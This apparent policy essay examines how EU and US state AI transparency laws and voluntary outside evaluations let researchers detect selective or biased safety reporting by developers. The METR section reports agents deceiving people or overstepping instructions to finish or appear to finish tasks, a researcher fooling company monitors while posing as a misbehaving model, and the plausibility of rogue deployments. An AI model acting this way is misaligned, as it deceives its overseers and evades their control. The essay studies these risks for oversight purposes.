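Measure 7.3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers to include all relevant test results in their model reports and to describe the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation. Where applicable, they must compare the scores with human baselines, which are people's scores on the same tests. They must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks.

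Measure 7.4 adds any available reports from outside evaluators, so a single filing could contain both the developer's results and an outside evaluator's. The public summary need only describe the results at a high level.

With the full reports, researchers could use human baselines to detect differences in difficulty. Suppose a model scores 55% on Alder's version of a laboratory test and 65% on an outsider's version, while equally skilled groups of experts score 60% and 70%. The model is five points below the experts on both versions, so the ten-point difference between its scores is probably due to the outsider using an easier test rather than Alder understating the model's ability.

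The random samples would help researchers check elicitation and grading. If a model refused 40% of the questions on a test of dangerous capabilities, five samples would include at least one refusal 92% of the time. Readers who saw a refusal would know that the score partly reflected the model's safeguards, not just its ability.

Grading mistakes are rarer, so researchers would have to pool samples to study them. If graders misjudge 10% of answers, five samples will contain no mistake 59% of the time. At five samples per evaluation, eight developers with six evaluations each would supply 240 samples, with about 24 mistakes. If 19 of those mistakes lowered a danger score, chance would be an implausible explanation, because a split that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time if mistakes in either direction were equally likely. The Code calls for inputs and outputs but doesn't mention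 the developer's grade for each output, so the AI Office would have to request the grades too.

### Tests that never appear

A developer can report only true scores and still mislead by choosing which to report. Suppose a developer, Alder, tests its model for dangerous capabilities three times, and chance typically moves each score by four points. If Alder publishes only the lowest score, it will be about 3.4 points too low on average. An outsider could detect this bias by repeating many such tests and comparing the results with Alder's published scores. If Alder didn't report a test at all, the outsider would have no score from Alder to compare.

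Neither STREAM nor Measure 7.3 solves this. Most of STREAM's criteria apply to the tests that a developer chooses to include, so a report could receive a full score even if the developer omitted every worrying result. Measure 7.3 does require all relevant results, but the developer initially decides which results are relevant, and the AI Office can't easily notice that a test is missing if it didn't know the test existed.

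Interviews for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* suggest that developers omit some results because of how they would look. One developer employee said that companies avoid looking bad on environmental impact, so "they just don't report anything." Another said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, if they affect business metrics or "if regulation forces us". These are a few people's accounts, and they concern social harms more than weapons. But a researcher who assumed that results were missing at random would run a considerable risk of error.

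Registering evaluation plans in advance would make omissions countable, as trial registries do in medicine. Before testing a model, a developer would file a dated list with:

- every test it intends to run and the model version it will use;
- the number of runs, the settings and the scoring rule;
- the score that would count as evidence of a dangerous ability.

The last item would also help show whether the developer changed a threshold after seeing the result. For each registered test, the developer would later need to report a result or explain why there is none. Anyone with the list and the model report could then calculate the share of tests without reported results.

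Suppose six developers register 120 tests for dangerous capabilities and report the results of 96. The AI Office obtains the other 24 results and finds that nine (38%) crossed the registered score, compared with 12 of the 96 reported results (13%). If the omissions were unrelated to the results, at least nine of the 21 high scores would be among the unreported tests less than 1% of the time. This evidence of selective reporting would be weaker if most of the nine came from one model.

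Developers sometimes have good reasons to drop a test, such as when its questions have leaked or it doesn't work on a new kind of model. They should be free to drop it as long as they record the reason and whether they had already seen the score. They should also be free to add tests, because a rigid plan would discourage staff from following up unexpected behaviour. Researchers could analyse the unplanned tests separately.

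The harder problem is that a developer could run tests privately and register only the ones whose results it liked. A developer can run a test overnight without anyone outside knowing, whereas a drug company can't easily hide a trial with hundreds of patients. Requiring developers to register plans before training ends would help, since the final model wouldn't exist yet, though they could still learn a lot from earlier versions. Auditors could also compare the registered plans with the logs of the computers that ran the tests. The plans would also need to be specific, because almost any report would satisfy a promise to "evaluate cyber capabilities".

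Registration of test plans seems to be rare so far. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to a registered plan, and it is empty for all 635 benchmarks. Some testers may have registered plans without adding a link, but the database gives researchers no list of planned tests, so they can't use it to count how many are missing.

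## What current and proposed laws let outsiders study

None of the four main laws on frontier AI makes developers register their tests in advance, so researchers can't use these laws to count missing results. The European Union asks developers for the most documentation, but nearly all of it goes to the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2 of the EU Code, developers publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce severe risks. California makes developers publish more but gives them little guidance on how to write it, and it keeps their summaries of risks from internal use confidential. New York and Illinois copied most of California's text.

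### Who files what

The table shows the rules as of December 2026. The start dates come from METR's guide and the rest from the legal texts.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Who files | Large frontier developers; smaller ones file only basic facts about models, and incidents | As California | As California | Signatories whose models fall under the severe-risk rules |
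| What triggers a filing | Release of a new or substantially modified model, a material change to the framework, an incident | As California | As California | A model going on the market, a framework update, a material change in a model or its risks, an incident |
| Regular filings | Summary of risks from internal use every three months; framework review every year | As California, plus a company disclosure statement every two years | As California, plus a disclosure statement and an audit every year | Model report every six months for the most capable models; framework assessment every year |
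| Format | Free | Free, but regulators may add rules | Risk summaries must be machine-readable | Detailed list of contents, free format |
| Recipient | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Public; Department of Financial Services | Public; Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| What the public sees | Framework and a report on each released model | As California | As California, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where necessary |
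| What developers may redact | Trade secrets, and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety, national security or other legal duties | As California | As California | From model reports to the AI Office, only what national security law requires; more from public summaries |
| How long they keep records | Redacted passages for five years | As California | As California; full audit report for as long as a model is in use, plus five years | Evaluation records for ten years after release; incident records for at least five |

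Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, must show by other means that they comply with the AI Act. They might not file the same documents as signatories, so the AI Office's data on the two groups could be hard to combine.

In all four places, the fullest report is due when a model reaches customers. The California Legislature defined deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a developer that keeps its strongest model in-house publishes no report on it. This can distort the public record even if every developer behaves well. Suppose ten models score close to a threshold, and the developers of the three that score above it keep them in-house, as they had promised. The public record then contains only the seven models below the threshold. If scores were equally likely to fall on either side, all seven would fall below it by chance less than 1% of the time,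 so a researcher might suspect manipulation where there was none.

Developers also decide when an update is large enough to need a new report. California only asks them to explain in their frameworks how they decide. If Birch files after every notable update and Cedar only after major releases, Birch might file six reports a year and Cedar two. In a simple average of all reports, Birch would count three times as much as Cedar. Researchers can correct for this by averaging each developer's reports first, but they will still know less about Cedar.

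The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use don't depend on release dates, so they could become the most regular series of disclosures under any of these laws. Eight developers would file 32 summaries a year. In California, though, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the Office of Emergency Services in writing, while in New York and Illinois the regulator has to agree. If developers file in different months, their summaries will be harder to compare.

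Signatories to the EU Code must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. If eight signatories did this for one model each, the AI Office would have 80 dated reports after five years. It may receive fewer, because a developer can skip an update if the model's abilities haven't changed, if a more capable model is coming within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed.

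Under the Code, a developer normally delivers its model report by the day of release, but the AI Office may allow up to 15 more business days if the developer files an interim report. The Code requires the interim report to justify the release, but not to include the risk estimates or test results. A developer could therefore finish its risk estimate after three weeks of public use, when it already knows some of what users have done with the model. To score such an estimate, researchers would need to know when the developer made it as well as when it filed the report.

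Five years is a short time to keep the redacted passages. If the five years run from publication, a developer could delete passages redacted in January 2027 by January 2032, just as a sixth yearly round of data arrived. A researcher who only gained access then would be unable to see what was redacted from the first round. The state laws also don't require developers to keep old versions of their frameworks online, so outsiders have to save their own copies.

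### How much the laws say about format

For each new model, SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The act doesn't set a length for the summary or require it to include even one score. On a literal reading, Alder might comply with something close to this: "We assessed cyber risk under our framework. The model did not reach our threshold. One outside company took part, and we took no further steps."

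New York's wording is slightly stricter than California's. A California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" matters such as thresholds, while a New York one must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. This may make the documents longer, but not necessarily easier to compare.

The Illinois General Assembly requires machine-readable summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims" but doesn't specify their fields, so a file with the entry "cyber risk: low" might comply.

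In the EU, developers have to cover a long list of topics but can do so in their own way. The European Commission offers a Model Documentation Form for the Code's transparency chapter, in which companies record basic information about their models. The safety chapter has no equivalent, although its contents are what researchers most need in a common format.

### Incident reports

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has happened. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The EU's deadlines depend on the harm.

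| Serious incident under the EU Code | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious damage to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The states define incidents so narrowly that the record may stay almost empty. Stealing a model, tampering with it, or losing control of it counts if it causes death or injury. A catastrophic risk that comes true also counts, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, an incident counts if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that broke into a company's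 network and did $10 million of damage would not qualify if it injured nobody and didn't deceive its developer. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, called this a mistake.

The EU's definition would probably cover more of these events, because it includes serious cyberattacks that hurt nobody. Developers must also report any patterns they find that may be connected to an incident, such as data on near misses. Near misses are more common than disasters, so researchers would have more outcomes to compare with forecasts.

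The reports also differ in what they must include. California's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of a model. It need not cover which model was involved or what the developer had previously said about the risk. EU reports must identify the model and describe the harm, the chain of events and the root cause.

Early reports can be wrong, especially those due within 72 hours. In the EU, a developer must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In the states, a developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report. State data might therefore mix uncorrected early reports with amended ones, and the mix could differ between developers.

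California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule as an acceptable substitute for the state's, even if the federal rule doesn't require reports to California. If developers switched to it, California could receive fewer reports even if the number of incidents stayed the same. The New York State Senate avoided this problem by requiring developers that use a federal substitute to send New York a copy of each report. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits.

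### What agencies and auditors will publish

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 doesn't require the office to publish the report, though a report to a legislature may well become public. The report will not cover the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. Developers submit those confidentially through the same portal as incident reports, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and only staff with a specific need to know may see them. Neither the summaries nor the incident reports are available through public records requests.

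Researchers can't match an anonymous incident to the company that called that kind of incident unlikely. But if every developer forecast how many critical safety incidents all developers would report to California the next year, researchers could compare those forecasts with the anonymous total and with each other. This would work only if California publishes an exact count, and the count may often be zero because the definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow.

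New York's first yearly report is due in January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Both must include anonymized incident data and any other information the agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The agencies could use the clause on other relevant information, which has no equivalent in SB 53, to add totals from the confidential summaries, such as how many developers raised their rating of a risk during the year.

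Illinois will also produce the only audit reports. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and its own high-level summary of the findings. The full report must cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and model reports;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements;
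- the developer's internal controls;
- the auditor's methods, staff and conflicts of interest, and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed.

Researchers could count the deviations, but a drop in the count could have more than one cause. If auditors found 12 deviations among eight developers in 2028 and six deviations in 2029, the developers might have become more careful, or the auditors less thorough. The description of methods would help researchers tell which. An audit could also show that Alder ran every test it had promised, but not whether Alder's scores were too low.

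The auditor may see the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes, but Illinois officials receive the redacted audit report. If they ask for access, the developer may still redact the report. A private auditor could therefore know more about a developer than the agency that supervises it.

### Which studies each law allows

The next table shows who could carry out each study using only what developers must file. "Thresholds" means testing whether developers loosen thresholds as scores approach them, and "commitments" means tracking changes in the text of frameworks.

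| Law | Calibration of forecasts | Comparison of risk estimates | Movement of thresholds | First-party against third-party scores | Revision of commitments | Incidents against prior estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible | Public | Regulator only |
| New York RAISE Act | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible | Public | Regulator only |
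| Illinois SB 315 | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible | Public | Regulator only |
| EU AI Act and Code | Regulator only | Regulator only | Regulator only | Regulator only | Regulator only | Regulator only |

The three state laws require much the same documents, so together they provide little more data than one would. Apart from the Illinois audit and the machine-readable file, a developer can satisfy all three with one framework and one report per model.

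The public can track changes to developers' commitments in the states because developers must publish each materially changed framework with a justification. Zhu's study of silent revisions is an example of the research that public frameworks allow. Changes to thresholds are harder to study because researchers also need the latest score and the date the developer learned it, and the states don't require developers to disclose either. The threshold itself may also be missing, since California requires developers to describe how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" but not to publish the thresholds.

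State regulators can compare an incident with a developer's earlier estimates, even though nobody can compare the estimates of different developers, because each incident needs only one company's earlier statement. If Cedar told California in March that its models were very unlikely to evade monitoring, and reported in June that one had done so, an official would see the conflict without knowing what Birch means by "very unlikely". But with so few incidents, the official would learn about single cases, not about a bias. The states also don't require any particular estimate, so Cedar might have said nothing about evading monitoring.

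Outsiders in the EU come closest to having what they need for comparisons of first-party and third-party scores. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market. This includes the versions with the fewest safeguards, so evaluators can measure a model's abilities without refusals interfering. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can't delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. Outsiders could therefore publish good third-party scores, but the developers' own scores would remain with the AI Office. The office could make a public comparison possible by releasing only the developers' scores on the same tests.

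The comparison of risk estimates is the least certain of the EU entries. The AI Office receives an estimate of probability and severity for every severe risk, but some estimates may be words such as "moderate" instead of numbers. The Office could compare the numerical estimates immediately, but it would have to ask the other developers what their words mean.

The AI Office can check a developer's forecast of when it will reach its next tier against later model reports, which show when it did. Signatories also make vaguer forecasts in each model report, where they describe how they intend to develop the model over the next six months and how the abilities of future versions may differ. A forecast such as "better at long programming tasks" would be hard to score, but the office would know within a year or so whether it was roughly right.

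Even where access is "regulator only," the regulator may not do the study. The AI Office has to read each report to decide whether a company complies, but it could do that for years without putting the numbers in one table.

### Rules that could still change

New York could improve its entries without a new act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the rulemaking power of the Department of Financial Services as broad. The office that runs the programme may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It also writes the form for the disclosure statement that every large developer must file. The statement covers details such as ownership and contacts by default, but it must contain "all the information required by the office". The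 office might be able to add a few questions with numerical answers, though developers could argue that the Legislature had only company details in mind.

New York and Illinois will also publish lists of the large developers that have filed these statements. A researcher who finds seven model reports needs such a list to tell whether seven companies or twelve should have filed one.

California is reconsidering its rules too. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). A November press release from his office, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for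 International Peace, argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. That is plausible, because New York and Illinois closely followed the original text. If California adopted a standard form, other states could copy it too.

California may also change who has to file. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. If the Legislature raised the computing threshold, some companies might no longer have to file, and researchers would need to recalculate earlier averages using only the companies still required to file.

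### Federal proposals

The United States has no federal law of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals by members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so developers would still have to publish the frameworks that California requires. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress opens in January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

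The largest gap in the state laws is the lack of outside test scores, which government evaluations could supply. If one federal tester gave every model the same tests, researchers could compare each developer's scores with those of the same outsider. At present, the difference between a developer's scores and an outsider's might look larger for Alder than for Birch merely because a more skilled laboratory tested Alder's model. Outsiders would benefit only if the regulator published its scores or gave them access, and developers would still have to report their own scores on the same tests.

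Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. It could therefore add test results without a common threshold, and researchers would still have to measure each model against a threshold its own developer had set.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Regulators would then have a file on every model submitted, including those they refused, which would partly solve the problem of the ten models near a threshold. Turner and colleagues used similar files at the Food and Drug Administration to find antidepressant trials that had never appeared in a journal. Models that a developer never submitted would still be missing. Developers would also have more reason to report low risks, since approval might depend on the risks they report.

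The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see tests a developer ran but never reported, and perhaps models it never meant to release. They could also record when a model first showed an ability, which may be months before the developer announces it. For research on forecasts, this access would be the most valuable addition in any of the three proposals, if the evaluators kept dated records in a common form. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in mid-2027, the records would begin around the end of 2028.

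The same draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. To enforce a limit, officials would have to measure growth repeatedly, which would help researchers. But a limit would change the outcomes developers had tried to forecast. If Alder expected a dangerous ability within 12 months and a limit delayed it to month 20, Alder's forecast would look eight months too early even if its understanding of the technology was sound. Researchers would need to know when each limit applied and to analyse forecasts made before and after it separately.

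## What voluntary commitments let outsiders study

Anthropic and OpenAI have already let private evaluators work inside their companies, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers also publish frameworks, risk reports and test scores that go beyond what the law requires. Because each company chooses how much to reveal, outsiders can sometimes learn more from these documents than from any legal filing, but they can rarely find the same information for two companies.

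### Promises made in Seoul and to the G7

Companies that signed the Seoul summit commitments agreed to state the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. The text doesn't prescribe a format or call for a number. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recommended that two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), publish a full framework.

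Outsiders can track how the published frameworks change, as Zhu did in the study of silent revisions. These voluntary documents now have some legal force. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely.

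In 2023 the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers, known as the Hiroshima code. The OECD opened a reporting framework for it in February 2025. Companies answer a seven-part questionnaire, on topics ranging from risk evaluation to labelling AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organizations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but also telecommunications companies that train no frontier models.

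The OECD asks every participant the same questions, but they are about practices, such as how a company identifies risks, and the answers are prose. An answer such as "We test our models for dangerous abilities before release" gives no date or score, so researchers can't later measure how far off it was or in which direction. They can compare a company's answers from one round to the next to see whether it has dropped a practice. The OECD could turn this into a forecasting survey with little extra work by adding a few questions with numerical answers and deadlines.

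### Outside tests in model reports

Developers often give outsiders early access to a model and publish some of the findings in the model report. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking.

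OpenAI describes its outside testing as open-ended, with teams applying their own methods. This helps find dangers the developer overlooked, but it rarely produces scores from both the developer and an outside team on the same test. A mandate could secure both kinds of evidence by reserving part of each outside team's time for repeating the developer's own tests.

METR has the longest series of such evaluations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with developers, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover Chinese models, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. A series from one tester is useful for checking forecasts. If OpenAI and Anthropic each predicted how their next model would do on METR's tests, outsiders could check both predictions by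 the same method.

### Risk reports with a published second opinion

Outsiders read the private version of Anthropic's periodic risk reports and publish reviews of them, an arrangement no law provides for. METR published five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. When reviewing the February 2026 report's section on automated research, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

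METR kept its original review (METR, 2026) online next to the updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can still see its first judgement, just as they can see an insurer's old estimates in Schedule P.

The August report shows how much a public version can leave out. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private data for one indicator.

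Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the speed of AI progress, so it matters how close the speedup is to a factor of two. A researcher with only the public sentence couldn't tell whether Anthropic's estimate was 1.2 or 1.97. The sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, and one case can't establish a bias, but researchers would need the private number to include this case in a study.

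### The Frontier Risk Report

Anthropic's reports cover only one company. In November 2025, METR (2025) announced a plan to assess several companies and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. METR first tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and had four steps:

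1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes while it works. It also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which non-public information METR could disclose.
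4. METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response.

METR divided its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To measure means, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

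METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, which stood in for a model's reasoning.

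METR concluded that agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment but could not make it hard to shut down. It expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. METR gave no probability or date for this forecast, so a second report could confirm only its direction.

### What a repeated series would allow

METR designed the exercise to be repeated on a schedule, whether or not a company has just released a model. It therefore covers models that companies keep in-house, which the state laws leave out of the public record.

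If METR examined the same four companies twice a year for five years, it would have 40 assessments, all by one outsider following one procedure. If it also asked each company to predict the results of the next round, it could score the predictions six months later. METR could also record when an ability first appeared inside a company, and compare each company's own test scores with METR's scores for the same internal model.

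The public would learn less from the series. Because METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies, readers would have ten statements about the industry instead of 40 about individual companies. They could follow the industry trend but couldn't estimate developer effects.

The procedure would also have to be the same for every company. In the pilot, only Anthropic's monitoring had been through the three-week test. A company that allows harder tests will have more of its weaknesses found, so it could look worse than a company with poorer monitoring that nobody has attacked. METR has since narrowed this gap. In October 2026, it described a similar three-week test at OpenAI, which also found new vulnerabilities.

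METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026. The second exercise on its list, dated August to October 2026, appears to be a different study, which covers only Anthropic and measures how fast research there was speeding up.

### What the silent exit costs

Any company could leave the pilot without public notice until it had approved the release of its information. Since METR wrote its private reports before asking for that approval, a company could read METR's findings about itself and then withdraw. Four companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether any others joined and left.

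Suppose METR carried out 100 company assessments and 30 of them revealed a serious problem. If companies withdrew in half of those 30 cases and in no others, 85 assessments would remain, 15 of them with a serious problem, so readers would see a rate of 18% instead of the true 30%. If METR also published the number of withdrawals, readers could work out that the true rate lay between 15% and 30%.

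The exit option also affects companies that stay. METR let them redact or anonymize information, and mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It writes that its need for good relationships with companies influenced both the exit option and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

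METR nevertheless stands by its conclusions and says the companies redacted nothing important to those conclusions, apart from cases noted in the report. A stricter pilot might have had fewer participants, so letting companies withdraw was probably reasonable for a first attempt. In a long series, however, hidden withdrawals could create a false trend. For example, if the riskiest company left before the third round, the industry would appear to have become safer.

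### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, with company laptops, desks and internal tools. Bank regulators similarly keep examiners on site at large banks. As Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains, companies can't publish everything relevant to safety, so evaluators examine private evidence and share their reasoned conclusions. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators.

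OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and described assessments involving four organizations. The terms are known in most detail for two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, which both study how AI models behave.

| Evaluator | Staff and time | Subject | What the company can keep out of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Models, incidents and safety practices | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture |
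| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Intellectual property, other non-public information and every result about internal-only models |

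METR will also look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers but will publish some of what it learns.

Neither company can veto a report, but OpenAI may ask for a delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay does little harm to a study of bias as long as the evaluator records the date of each finding.

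The restriction on internal-only models does more harm. Transluce will test at least one such model but can publish results only about released ones, so its public report will have the same gap as the state laws. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may, however, say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who are not on an approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told NPR that none of the evaluators can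 read OpenAI's internal messages.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### What redaction left of METR's findings

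METR staff had already spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this study, a broader right than it had under the terms for the six embedded staff. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

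Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the figure fell to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first would matter a great deal to a study of bias, because it would mean one developer's past numbers had erred in a known direction. An outsider would need the underlying data to decide between them.

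A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report because the information could help other developers advance faster. White (2026) accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The conflict between secrecy and verification seems real, since details of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to competitors. But researchers would not need most of those details if Anthropic let METR publish each forecast or rating, its date and the later outcome.

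METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Transluce will go further and report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. If Transluce asked for 20 sets of test results and received 14, readers would know that six were missing and might differ from the rest.

### Turning safety claims into forecasts

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific claims by developers. One claim Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models have not attempted to subvert their developer's controls during internal use. If the developer first stated how confident it was in a claim like this, the evaluator's verdict could resolve that forecast.

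Suppose five developers each submit four safety claims a year for three years and give every claim a 90% chance of holding up. Evaluators confirm 45 of the 60. The developers' mean signed error is 0.90 − 0.75 = +0.15, so they were overconfident about their own safety by 15 percentage points. If the claims were independent, that gap would be about 3.9 standard errors. It would be fewer if one discovery about training methods had refuted the same claim at several companies. The evaluators could also be wrong, particularly about whether a model did something nobody noticed, so they should be allowed to answer "not enough evidence."

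### How scorers turn prose into numbers

Outsiders without special access can score what companies publish. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 yes-or-no indicators and gives a company one point for each item it discloses adequately. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the first indicator concerns how the developer acquires training data. OpenAI wrote that it used public information, data from partners, and information from users and human trainers. The scorers quoted this passage and gave OpenAI no point for the indicator.

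The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition added new indicators and companies, so the drop in the average doesn't measure how much any one company's disclosure declined. To compare the two years, a researcher would first have to recalculate the scores using only the companies and indicators that appear in both.

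The Future of Life Institute's index relies on expert judgement. For the summer 2026 edition, staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, 35 carried over from the previous edition. They also sent a survey, which five companies answered. Seven reviewers then graded each company in six areas and chose for themselves how to weight the evidence. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3), OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and Mistral came last with an F (0.33).

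The institute publishes the average grades but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. If it released the individual grades with codes in place of reviewers' names, researchers could separate the effect of a strict reviewer from that of a weak company, much as a multilevel model separates question effects from developer effects.

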